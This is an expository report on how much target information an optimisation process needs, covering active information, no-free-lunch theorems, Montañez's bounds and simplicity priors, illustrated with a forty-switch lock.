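# How much information about its target an optimisation process needs

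## What is target information, and how is it measured?

An optimisation process is any procedure that works through a set of possibilities and ends on one that ranks high by some standard. Examples include natural selection, a chess program choosing a move, the training of a neural network and a person trying keys in a door. Good outcomes are usually a tiny share of the possible ones, so a process that reaches them reliably must rely on more than luck. It needs target information, which is whatever the process starts with or picks up along the way that is statistically dependent on which possibilities count as success. Target information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

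A lock with forty switches, each either up or down, has 2^40 settings, about 1.1 trillion, and only one opens it. A searcher who tries 1,000 settings a second and never repeats one will go through half of them on average, which takes about 17 years. If a reliable informant reveals the correct positions of thirty switches, only 1,024 settings remain, and the search takes about a second at most.

| Switches the searcher knows | Settings left | Average search at 1,000 tries a second |
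|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion | 17 years |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 6 days |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 1,024 | half a second |

Each further bit halves the work, whether it is the first or the thirtieth.

### Difficulty and active information

The search space is the set of all candidates a process could end on, here the lock's 2^40 settings. The target is the subset that counts as success, here a single setting. Difficulty in bits is log2 of the ratio of the search space's size to the target's size, so the lock's difficulty is 40 bits. If 1,024 settings opened it, the difficulty would be 30 bits, because 2^40 / 1,024 = 2^30.

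*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) adds a third component to the definition of a search problem, an external information resource. This is any finite string of bits that the search can consult, such as training data, a scoring function or a noisy measurement. The target is hidden, so anything the search learns about it while running must come through this resource, which may be accurate, irrelevant or misleading. For the lock, the resource consists of the informant's tip and the lock's response to each try.

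To measure how much a tip helps a search, Dembski and Marks (2009) define three quantities in *Conservation of Information in Search*. Endogenous information is the difficulty again, −log2 p, where p is the chance that a blind random draw hits the target. Exogenous information is the difficulty that remains, −log2 q, where q is the chance of success for a search that uses the available information. Active information is the difference, log2(q/p). For the forty-switch lock, p is 2^−40 and q, the chance that a single try succeeds after the tip, is 2^−10, so the endogenous, exogenous and active information are 40, 10 and 30 bits.

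Dembski and Marks give the example of a lock with five ten-digit wheels and a burglar who has time for eight tries. A burglar who knows nothing about the combination has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock, which corresponds to 13.6 bits of endogenous information. If the burglar knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, the exogenous information falls to 8.61 bits, and the active information is 5.00 bits, one for each wheel. Both burglars get eight tries, so the difference comes only from what they know. Dembski and Marks also show that Q random tries yield about log2 Q bits of active information relative to a single try, so a comparison that gave one burglar more tries would count the extra tries as knowledge of the combination.

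Active information can be negative. Someone who believes that all the digits are odd when they are all even would do better guessing at random. Milder errors reduce the chance of success by less. Suppose the searcher on the forty-switch lock is 90 per cent confident that the first switch is up, and makes a single guess, setting that switch up with probability 0.9 and the others at random. If the switch is up, the chance of success is 1.8 times that of blind guessing, a gain of 0.85 bits. If it is down, the chance is a fifth of that of blind guessing, a loss of 2.3 bits.

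Nobody can read q off the code of a complicated program. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) proposes running the search many times independently, estimating the active information from the outcomes, and testing whether the results differ from those of an untuned search. One version gives each outcome x a score f(x) and multiplies its probability under blind search by a factor that grows exponentially with θf(x). The search is blind at θ = 0 and favours high scores more strongly as θ increases.

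Dembski is best known as an advocate of intelligent design, and he and Marks conclude from their measures that evolutionary algorithms should not be described as creating novel information. The measures are defined as log-ratios of two probabilities, so people can use them even if they reject the rest of the paper.

### Information about one thing in another

Active information scores a search by its chance of success. It is often more useful to measure how much a clue tells us about the target before deciding how to search with it. KL divergence and mutual information are the standard measures for this.

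Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. When the second distribution is uniform, the divergence equals log2 of the number of candidates minus the entropy of the first distribution, which is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A searcher who knows the positions of thirty of forty switches has an even spread over 1,024 settings, which lies 30 bits from uniform. An even spread over 1,024 settings that exclude the target is also 30 bits from uniform, so KL divergence measures how far a searcher has committed to some candidates, even if they are the wrong ones. In an example from Dembski and Marks, knowing how often each letter occurs in English is worth about 0.7 bits per character to someone searching for an English phrase, but the same knowledge would badly mislead a search for *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E.

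Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the informant hands over a sheet listing all forty switch positions, and each entry has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. Each entry removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average, so the whole sheet carries about 21 bits about the correct setting. An accurate sheet for some other lock is just as long but carries no information about this lock's setting.

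A searcher who enters the sheet as written opens the lock on the first try about 1.5 per cent of the time, because 0.9 to the fortieth power is about 0.015. The active information for that try is nearly 34 bits, well above the 21 bits of mutual information. The two figures differ because active information takes the logarithm of an average chance of success, while mutual information averages logarithms, which gives full weight to the uncertainty that remains when the first try fails.

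Regularities that exist before any clue arrives count too. If the manufacturer ships every lock with the first ten switches up, the distribution of correct settings is already 10 bits from uniform. Montañez keeps this term separate from the mutual information in his upper bound on how well a search can do. This separation makes sense because a searcher may have the manufacturer's habit built in and never receive a message about this particular lock.

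Description length is the number of bits in the shortest description of a thing, given some stated background knowledge. "All switches up" takes only a few bits in any sensible code, but a typical setting needs about 40. There are fewer than 2^30 descriptions shorter than 30 bits, so fewer than one setting in a thousand can have one. The length also depends on the background knowledge. If the correct setting spells out the first forty binary digits of pi, its description is short only for a searcher who has the concept of pi.

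A target that is very hard to hit blindly can therefore be very easy to describe. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post discussed below, proposed the task of printing ten million bits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the difficulty is 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can print either one. The set of ten-million-bit strings that play as a pleasant song is a far larger target, but hitting it is much harder for a human programmer. The reply was that the programmer has already found the short program for the first task without noticing the effort. The first task is harder for a searcher that can only submit strings to a tester that answers pass or fail.

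### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calculates optimisation power from the outcome a process achieves. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and takes the negative log2 of that fraction. An outcome that only one random draw in a million would equal or beat represents about 20 bits of optimisation power, and opening the forty-switch lock represents 40.

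To compute optimisation power, someone has to supply a preference ordering. Suppose the search stops with 39 of the 40 switches right, so the door stays shut. If all that matters is whether the door opens, every setting is at least as good as this one, and the optimisation power is zero. If the ordering instead ranks settings by how many switches are right, only 41 settings do as well or better, and the optimisation power is 34.6 bits.

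Someone must also choose a baseline, the distribution of outcomes expected without optimisation, and a figure in bits means little unless its author states that baseline. If all settings are equally likely, opening the lock is a 40-bit event. If instead half of all owners leave the lock on its factory setting, all switches up, and the baseline is a passer-by who tries that setting first, then opening a lock left on it counts for zero bits, because the passer-by would have opened it too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, explicitly includes the default distribution in the definition. One commenter there objected that choosing the default is almost the whole problem. Tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of what the measure was supposed to reveal. Earlier in the discussion,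 another commenter had answered a more general worry about priors by explaining that the quantity is meant to express how surprised an observer would be if they assumed no optimiser was present. That seems right as a reading of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't make the default any easier to choose.

The ordering also discards how much better one outcome is than another, and the review found no satisfactory fix. One attempt measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, but a sufficiently bad outcome could then make the score arbitrarily low even if it had zero probability. Another, by John Wentworth, turns a utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length under a code built for that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but doubling every utility doubles the number of bits without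 changing the preferences.

The measure also does not distinguish skill from luck or inside knowledge. In another comment under the 2008 post, a village idiot gains more optimisation power than Einstein by learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This is an objection to the measure as an account of intelligence, but it is correct for the purposes of this report, because a password is purely target information.

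### What is wanted, how the world works, and effort

A searcher may lack three things that are easily confused: information about which target is wanted, information about how the world works, and computing effort.

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, shows that the information needed to select the same thing depends on the set it is selected from. In his example, Ashby needs a plumber, knows two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

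The lock can be extended in the same way. Put sixteen doors in a corridor, each with its own forty-switch lock, and let the employer want the papers behind one of them. Saying which door takes 4 bits. A locksmith who knows all sixteen combinations can open any door at once and, without those 4 bits, has one chance in sixteen of opening the right one. A burglar who knows the door and nothing about its lock faces 17 years of work. (Decision theory has a formal version of the split between goals and knowledge of the world.)

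Dembski and Marks contrast knowing something about a safe's combination with knowing how the lock works, for instance that one can listen to the tumblers. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had already calculated how much the second kind of knowledge can help. His safe has ten dials with a hundred positions each. Blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks when it reaches its correct position, the average falls to five hundred. Knowing that the dials click lets the searcher get target information from sounds that would otherwise be noise, even though it does not favour any combination over another.

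Adding computing power extends a search by surprisingly few bits. Dembski and Marks point out that doubling a computer's speed adds one bit to what an exhaustive search can cover in a fixed time, and that running 1,024 machines in parallel adds ten. To match the informant's thirty bits by speed alone, the searcher on the forty-switch lock would need about a billion times as many tries per second. Quantum search cuts the number of steps to roughly its square root, which is still about a million for this lock. All of this assumes that the searcher can tell when the setting is right; if the lock never showed whether it was open, a billion machines would do no better than one.

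In Ashby's proposed amplifier, the designer names a condition, a random source generates candidates, and a testing device rejects them until the condition holds. He had built a small one, the Homeostat, from four interacting boxes of electrical components whose needles had to come to rest at the centre. It drew on about 300,000 random combinations and kept changing until the needles were stable, so the designer never had to work out which combination would work. This fits the principle Ashby states in *What is an Intelligent Machine?*, that selection better than chance can come only from information received and processed. The designer provided some of that information by setting the goal, and the boxes provided the rest by settling or failing to settle.

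Ashby hoped to give such a machine larger problems, such as finding a way to a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family living on less than £500 a year. He noted that the size of this selection depends on which other conditions its author might have named but did not. To apply this to human values, suppose a machine already has ample knowledge of the world and ample computing power. How many more bits would it take to direct it to outcomes that people would endorse on reflection, and could those bits come from a written specification, from people's behaviour and feedback, or from something the machine has already learned about people? In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), on the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, a speaker asked how much optimisation power it takes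 to reach a friendly AI beyond what it takes to build a general one.

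## Why does a search with no target information do no better than chance?

A searcher has no target information when it has no description of the goal, no clues about it, and no built-in habit that happens to suit the problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods, including picking candidates at random, have exactly the same average performance when every possible problem counts equally. Moving step by step towards higher values may seem more sensible than picking at random, but on average it does no better.

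### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of values. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a value, so the number of possible problems is the size of Y raised to the power of the size of X. An algorithm looks at the candidates it has already tried, along with their values, and picks one it has not tried. Take any sequence of values y1, …, ym that m tries might produce, and any two algorithms a and b. Then

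Σ_f P(y1, …, ym | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y1, …, ym | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over all possible functions f. It follows that any score that depends only on the values found, such as the best value so far, has the same average for both algorithms.

An example with three candidates, A, B and C, is enough to show this. Each candidate has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. Suppose the goal is to find a 1 within two queries. One searcher always queries A and then B. Another queries A, then queries B if A's value is 1 or C if it is 0.

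| Values of A, B, C | A, then B | A, then B after a 1 or C after a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both searchers find a 1 in six of the eight functions. The fixed order misses the function whose only 1 is at C, and the adaptive order misses the function whose only 1 is at B. In each column, each of the four possible sequences of values appears exactly twice, and the same would be true of any other rule for choosing two different candidates.

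The proof is by induction on the number of queries. Among the functions consistent with any set of results, half have a 0 at a given untried candidate and half have a 1. The next value therefore has the same distribution whichever untried candidate the algorithm picks, and the results so far give no reason to prefer one to another. This is the main step of the proof, and Wolpert and Macready show that it also holds for algorithms that choose at random.

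The ban on repeats matters because a search that repeats queries can do worse than the common average. A searcher who queries A twice, for example, finds a 1 in only four of the eight functions. Wolpert and Macready therefore count only distinct queries. They also leave out running time and exclude methods that inspect a problem's internal structure instead of just asking for the values of candidates.

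Wolpert and Macready point out that the theorem still holds if the average covers only the functions that result from shuffling a given list of values among the candidates. This seems a better model of the forty-switch lock than an average over all functions, since most functions on its 2^40 settings would let about half the settings open it. For the lock, the list contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, which leaves one function for each possible correct setting. Averaged over those functions, every search that makes 1,000 different tries has the same chance of opening the lock, about one in 1.1 billion, whether the searcher counts upwards in binary, flips switches at random or follows a theory of locks.

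If some problems are more likely than others, the chance of any outcome is a weighted sum over all functions, where each function's probability P(f) is multiplied by the chance that the algorithm produces the outcome on that function. Wolpert and Macready interpret this sum geometrically as a measure of how well the algorithm is aligned with the problems it meets. If the only 1 in the three-candidate example were always at C, the adaptive searcher would always succeed and the fixed one would always fail. On this view, target information is whatever aligns an algorithm with P(f), whether the designer put it there deliberately or the match is luck.

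### The same result for learning from examples

A parallel theorem covers learning, where the task is to predict the values of cases outside a set of training examples. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates it with two scientists who choose from the same list of learning methods. One uses cross-validation. She hides part of her data, checks which method predicts the hidden part best, and uses that method from then on. Her colleague runs the same check but uses the method that did worst. If every possible true function is given equal weight, and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions, the two scientists have the same expected error on new cases.

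Wolpert concedes that it is hard to imagine any scientist preferring the colleague's procedure, and hard to construct functions on which it wins. He concludes that scientists who trust cross-validation are making an assumption about which functions are likely, which they rarely dispute and nobody has managed to write down. That seems fair, and it is a much weaker claim than that cross-validation is unjustified.

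Many proofs in learning theory show that a method's error will be small whatever the true function is, and Wolpert explains that they only seem to conflict with the theorem because they measure error under different conditions. They typically fix the true function and average over the training sets it might have produced, and they often count error over all cases, including those in the training set. A scientist has one training set and does not know the function. To get from such a proof to a conclusion about new cases given that training set, the scientist must assume something about P(f), however large the set of cases.

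Two search algorithms with the same average score can still differ in how much they win by on individual functions. Wolpert and Macready construct an example with three candidates, three possible values and a scoring rule under which one algorithm beats the other by two points on one function but never loses by two points on any. The other algorithm makes up the difference with one-point wins. Wolpert speculates that such differences might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to its opposite, but he offers no proof.

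### How rare favourable problems are

The theorem concerns only average performance, so an algorithm could still do well on most problems, with terrible results on a few bringing down its average. Montañez rules this out for problems with small targets.

He measures success per query as q, the probability that a query lands in the target, averaged over the queries and over any randomness in the search. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) explains this choice by noting that searches differ in how many queries they make and that some, such as genetic algorithms, sample the same candidate more than once.

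Now fix an algorithm, and consider every possible pairing of a target containing k candidates with an external information resource, the string of bits that the search can consult. Let p be k divided by the size of the search space, which is the chance that one random draw succeeds. The share of these problems on which the algorithm's success rate reaches some level q_min is at most

p / q_min.

For a fixed resource, the search has a fixed probability distribution over the candidates, averaged over its queries. If the target can be any set of k candidates, each candidate belongs to a share p of the possible targets. The probability that the search places on the target therefore averages p across those targets, however the search spreads its guesses. Since this probability is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it can reach q_min for at most a share p/q_min of the targets. Otherwise,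 those targets alone would lift the average above p. The same bound holds for every resource, so it also holds across all resources together.

*Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) proves the middle step, that the average is always p, as a no-free-lunch theorem. Given this average, Markov's inequality limits how many exceptions there can be.

Montañez illustrates his framework with a security team that must guard hundreds of city landmarks, one of which is about to be attacked. The chance of catching the attacker is proportional to the share of officers at the landmark under attack. The team can't post half of its officers at each of three landmarks. Similarly, a searcher with a fixed tip about the forty-switch lock can give a success chance of one half to at most two of the 1.1 trillion settings. At most 1/q_min settings can be favoured, however large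 the search space is. Montañez concludes that no single scoring function can strongly favour many different targets.

In bits, the result is that a gain of b bits or more over random search occurs on at most a 2^−b share of problems. This follows because a gain of b bits means that q is 2^b times p. A searcher who has been told the positions of thirty switches reaches this limit exactly. Her single guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance for each of the 1,024 settings that agree with the tip, which is a 30-bit gain, and those settings make up exactly 2^−30 of the total. Her chance is zero for every other setting, so if the tip is wrong, she will never open the lock while she believes it.

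An earlier version of this result had a weakness, repaired in the later one, in that most of the targets it counts are too large for any search to gain much. *Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search* (Montañez, 2013) considers all possible targets and shows that at most a 2^−b share of them allow a gain of b bits or more, for b of at least 2 and search spaces with at least 19 elements. If a coin flip decides whether each candidate belongs to the target, about half of them will, and even a perfect search can gain only about 1 bit over a random draw. A gain of 2 bits requires a target that covers no more than a quarter of the space. With 20 candidates, only about 2 per cent of all possible targets are that small, well below the theorem's limit of 25 per cent.

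The 2013 theorem therefore mostly reflects how rare small targets are, as Montañez acknowledges. He also warns against reading it as a statement about hard problems. If random search does badly on a problem, the theorem does not imply that another search has at most a 2^−b chance of doing b bits better. *The Famine of Forte* comes closer to a result about hard problems by fixing the size of the target in advance, so that every problem it counts is equally hard for a random draw.

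### How far information can raise success

Both counts include every pairing of target and resource, so nearly all the resources in them have nothing to do with the target. In practice a searcher usually has a clue that depends on the target to some degree. For that case Montañez proves a separate bound on the success rate, averaged over whatever joint distribution of targets and resources actually holds:

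q ≤ (I(T;F) + D + 1) / difficulty.

I(T;F) is the mutual information between the target T and the resource F. D is the KL divergence between the distribution of targets before any clue arrives and a uniform distribution over all targets of the same size. It is 10 bits if the manufacturer ships every lock with the first ten switches up. The 1 allows for luck, because a guess either succeeds or fails, and a two-way outcome carries at most one bit of uncertainty. The difficulty of the lock is still 40 bits.

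The lock also illustrates the proof. Suppose all settings are equally likely, so D is zero, and the searcher receives a tip and makes one guess. If the guess succeeds, no uncertainty about the setting remains. If it fails, at most 40 bits remain. Not knowing whether it will succeed adds at most 1 bit. A searcher with success rate q therefore has at most 40(1 − q) + 1 bits of uncertainty on average after the tip. A tip that carries I bits leaves an average uncertainty of 40 − I bits, so 40 − I ≤ 40(1 − q) + 1, which rearranges to q ≤ (I + 1)/40.

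Two informants each supply 30 bits of information on average. The all-or-nothing informant reveals the whole 40-bit setting three times in four and otherwise stays silent. The thirty-switch informant always reveals the same thirty switches, at one bit each. The table also includes a searcher with no tip and one who has the unreliable sheet from the previous section.

| Tip | Average information | Success of one guess | Upper bound |
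|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.025 |
| Sheet with entries 90 per cent reliable | 21 bits | 0.015 | 0.56 |
| Thirty switches, every time | 30 bits | 0.001 | 0.775 |
| Whole setting, three times in four | 30 bits | 0.75 | 0.775 |

The bound is nearly exact for the all-or-nothing informant, where the gap of 0.025 comes entirely from the allowance for luck, but it is almost 800 times too high for the thirty-switch informant.

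The difference comes from how the missing information is distributed. Both informants leave an average of 10 bits missing, but the thirty-switch informant leaves 10 missing every time, while the all-or-nothing informant leaves none missing on three occasions and all 40 on the fourth. Each missing bit halves the chance that a single guess succeeds, so one guess does best when the missing bits are concentrated on a few occasions, when the guess will almost certainly fail. The proof allows for this case by assuming that a failed guess may leave all 40 bits of uncertainty. With the thirty-switch tip, a failed guess leaves only 1,023 settings, or just under 10 bits.

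The thirty-switch informant is the worst case. If H bits of uncertainty remain, the most likely setting has a probability of at least 2^(−H), and averaging over occasions can only raise this minimum. With 30 bits of information on average, a searcher who enters the most likely setting therefore succeeds at least 1 time in 1,024 and at most 775 times in 1,000, and we can't narrow that range from the average alone.

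More guesses reverse the ranking. With 1,024 tries, the thirty-switch informant guarantees that the lock opens, because the searcher can try every remaining setting, whereas the all-or-nothing informant still leaves the searcher with almost exactly a 75 per cent chance. The two are equal at 768 tries. This is consistent with the bound, because q is success per query. Only one of the 1,024 queries finds the right setting, so q stays at about 0.001. The chance of at least one success in m queries can be as high as m times q. The allowance for luck alone puts the upper bound on q at 1/40, so across forty queries the theorem does not limit the search's overall chance of success.

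The bound is also uninformative if F includes more than the searcher can read. If F covers the lock's response to every possible try, it fully determines which setting opens the lock. The mutual information is then 40 bits and the bound is 41/40, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Yet a searcher who hasn't tried any settings still has only a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing correctly. The figures in the table therefore count only the tip, which the searcher receives before guessing. How quickly a searcher can learn the rest by trying settings is a separate question.

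### A classification example

Montañez applies the bound to a learning task in which a program must sort 100 test cases into two classes. There are 2^100 ways to do so, which he calls concepts, and one of them is correct. The target is the set of concepts that get at most 10 cases wrong. The resource is the set of training examples, and the program makes one query, which is the concept it outputs.

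The number of concepts within ten errors of the truth is the sum of the binomial coefficients from "100 choose 0" to "100 choose 10", about 19.4 trillion, or 2^44.1. The difficulty is therefore 100 − 44.1, or about 55.9 bits. Montañez gives 59, which comes from stopping the sum at nine errors (59.1 bits). That matches the phrase "less than 10%" elsewhere in his example, but his formula includes ten errors. Including concepts with ten errors makes the target about nine times larger and lowers the difficulty by about 3 bits. If the training examples carried 28 bits about the correct concept, the upper bound on success would be 52 per cent with the corrected difficulty and 49 per cent with the printed one.

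The example has a second problem, but the final result still holds. Montañez simplifies the calculation by assuming that all targets of the right size are equally likely, which makes D zero. In this task, though, every target is a cluster of concepts around the correct one, and hardly any set of 19.4 trillion concepts has that shape. Measured against all such sets, D would be about 10^15 bits, and the bound would exclude nothing. A proof that tracks the uncertainty about the correct concept avoids this problem. At most 44.1 bits of that uncertainty remain after a success, and at most 100 after a failure. If all 2^100 concepts are equally likely beforehand, this again gives q ≤ (I + 1)/55.9.

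He adds that once the mutual information reaches the difficulty, an algorithm that extracts it perfectly is guaranteed to succeed. This is correct for a lock with one right setting but wrong in general. Suppose two settings open the forty-switch lock, so the difficulty is 39 bits, and an informant reveals which switches differ between the two. That tip carries almost exactly 40 bits about the pair, but all 2^40 settings are still equally likely to open the lock, so the searcher's first guess is no better than before.

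Wolpert's learning theorem covers the version of the classification task in which every labelling of the training and test cases together is equally likely. The training labels are then independent of the test labels, so the mutual information is zero however many examples the program receives, and its chance of reaching 90 per cent accuracy is 2^−55.9. Examples can help only if something connects the cases the program has seen with those it hasn't.

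### Whether the counts describe real problems

These theorems limit averages and counts over collections of possible problems. To conclude that a particular algorithm will fail on the problems it actually meets, one would also have to assume that those problems are drawn evenly from the collection. Wolpert and Macready say that the problems facing any practitioner are certainly not evenly distributed, and that they chose the even average for theoretical reasons. Two decades later, Wolpert repeated that the theorems should not be read as support for an even distribution, which he described as a tool for proving other results.

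According to both papers, however, unevenness helps only if the searcher knows what form it takes. Suppose a searcher knows that the only 1 among candidates A, B and C is more likely to be at one of them than at the others, but not which one. The searcher still has no reason to query one candidate before another. Wolpert and Macready generalise this by averaging over all possible distributions of problems instead of over the problems themselves, and again find that every algorithm performs equally well on average. An algorithm has to reflect the specific structure of its problems to do better than chance.

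Philosophers have disputed whether the even distribution deserves special standing. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes Gerhard Schurz's objection that people who adopt it are strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is too irregular for induction to work. Wolpert has answered critics by asking them to justify whichever uneven distribution they prefer. The paper replies that one could equally demand a reason for postulating any distribution, including the even one, and notes that Wolpert has argued in other work that the even distribution has a preferred status.

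Schurz's objection seems right about what the even distribution assumes. If all functions are equally likely, the value of one candidate carries no information about the value of another, so a search learns from its results only which candidates to cross off. Someone can be ignorant of how the world works without assuming this. But the objection doesn't change the mathematics or identify which regularities a search should rely on.

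Favourable problems make up a small share of the collection whatever the real distribution is, and Montañez presents his counts of them as an answer to critics of the even distribution. But the counts don't show how often an algorithm will meet a favourable problem, because the real distribution could put nearly all its weight on that small share. For example, suppose every setting of a lock is paired with every sheet that names a full setting. The sheet is correct in only one pairing in 2^40, but a burglar with an honest informant meets only those correct pairings. Montañez accepts the general point when he writes that a net gain of information requires the true distribution to be biased towards problems that suit the algorithm.

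He also uses the counts to explain why researchers keep publishing new learning methods or turn to flexible ones with many adjustable settings, such as deep learning. The counts can't support this explanation on their own, because researchers choose methods for the problems people bring them, and those problems are not a sample from all possible pairings of targets and resources.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and shuffling the candidates never produces a function outside the set. They add that the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

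## Can the structure of the world supply the information?

The blind-search theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, or at least to every reshuffling of one. The main objection to applying them is that real problems are more regular. Similar candidates tend to have similar values, and simple patterns occur far more often than they would by chance. A search designed to exploit these regularities has an advantage before its first query.

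### When the theorem holds exactly

The no-free-lunch theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling any function's values among the candidates always produces a function in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found this condition, and Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, call such a set closed under permutation.

The three functions that place a single 1 at A, B or C form a closed set. Without the function that has its 1 at C, the set is no longer closed. A searcher who queries A and then B now always finds the 1, while one who queries A and then C finds it half the time.

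Closed sets are rare. The eight functions on A, B and C fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain, and a closed set must include each group whole or not at all. That leaves 15 closed sets out of 255 non-empty ones. In general, Igel and Toussaint show that the number of closed sets is 2^g − 1, where g is the number of such groups. With eight candidates and two values there are 511 closed sets out of about 10^77, or roughly 4 in 10^75. (The paper prints a figure below 10^−170 for this case, which does not follow from its formula.)

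On its own, this count is weak evidence about real problems. It treats every set of functions as equally likely to matter, which is the kind of even average the objection was meant to reject. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and offer a second argument, based on which candidates are neighbours. On the forty-switch lock, for instance, two settings are neighbours if they differ in one switch. A class of functions can't be closed if every jump in value between neighbours is smaller than the largest gap between any two values of a single function in the class. Shuffling the values of the function with that gap can put its highest and lowest values on neighbours. The new function then has a jump as large as the gap, so it lies outside the class. Capping the number of local minima, which are candidates with lower values than all their neighbours, also prevents a class from being closed.

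The forty-switch lock breaks the limit on jumps, because setting the last switch correctly moves its value across the full range, from 0 to 1. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore still applies to it. A lock that displays the number of correct switches stays within the limit, because flipping one switch changes the count by only 1 out of a range of 40. A searcher who flips one switch at a time and keeps each improvement opens this lock within 41 tries.

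Escaping the theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain. Igel and Toussaint show that when some functions are more likely than others, the theorem is exactly true only if all reshufflings of each function are equally likely, and that a distribution picked at random has probability zero of meeting this condition. But a distribution could come very close to meeting it, and then searches would differ only slightly in performance.

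*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that many researchers have concluded from such results that the theorem matters little for practical search. Others have looked for cases where particular searches have an advantage. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies a property that, in certain circumstances, makes searching among neighbours provably better than blind search. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) covers all 2^24 binary functions on the 24 orderings of four items, and finds that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others on restricted classes of functions.

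### Optimising simple functions

A more general proposal than smoothness is that simple functions are more likely than complicated ones. A function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This is its description length when the background knowledge is a programming language. The universal distribution gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit halves the probability. Running random coin flips as a computer program would produce roughly the same distribution. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, defend this distribution as a natural choice if we assume only that some unknown program generated the problem.

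They prove that there is a free lunch under this distribution whenever the search space is large enough. Applied to a lock, the proof compares "all switches up", which has a short description however many switches there are, with a setting that has no short description. The two corresponding functions are reshufflings of each other but have different probabilities, so the condition for the no-free-lunch theorem fails, and a burglar who tries simple settings first has an advantage.

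This advantage is limited. Everitt and colleagues also prove that the average number of tries needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the size of the search space for any strategy, even an uncomputable one. This is because a lock has a short description even when its combination has no pattern. A program describing the forty-switch lock has to state that one setting scores 1 and the rest score 0, and then specify the setting in about 40 bits, whereas a typical function with two values on the same space takes about 2^40 bits. All the single-setting locks together therefore keep at least some fixed share of the probability as the space grows, and if each lock is equally likely, a searcher must try about half the settings on average to open one.

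A few very hard cases can dominate this kind of average. If one problem in a thousand were a forty-switch lock and the searcher solved every other problem in one try, the average would still be about 550 million tries. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the fixed share may be tiny. In a related bound for searches that a computer can run, a 100-bit search program gives a factor of around 2^−100. For the forty-switch lock, that bound is far less than one try, so it rules nothing out.

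They also contrast optimisation with prediction, where a preference for simplicity is in a certain sense the best policy. In the lock example, someone who knows that a function is 1 at only one unknown setting, and 0 at the rest, can predict 0 everywhere and be wrong once in a trillion cases. A searcher with the same knowledge still has to find the setting.

### Simplicity in real data and neural networks

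In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) investigated the empirical questions of whether real data are simple and whether neural networks favour simple patterns.

They begin with their own no-free-lunch theorem. A model that predicts a dataset's labels better than chance can also be used to compress them, by storing the model along with corrections for its errors. Random labels hardly ever compress. Given a million random yes-or-no labels, a model whose description takes 100,000 bits can therefore remove at most about a tenth of the uncertainty about each label, and only by memorising some of them.

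Real datasets can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, a standard compression program, to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.4 gigabytes. When they shuffled the contents first, the compressed files were 837 megabytes and 9.7 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data. If the review file had been chosen uniformly at random from all files of its size, the chance of compressing it that far would have been less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. They also used trained neural networks to compress the labels of two image collections and most of a group of data tables.

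In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues gave tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays to convolutional networks, which are designed for images and treat nearby pixels as related. They packed the columns of each table into the pixels of an image, so the distance between two pixels was arbitrary. The networks still did well on new cases, and a mathematical bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of that performance.

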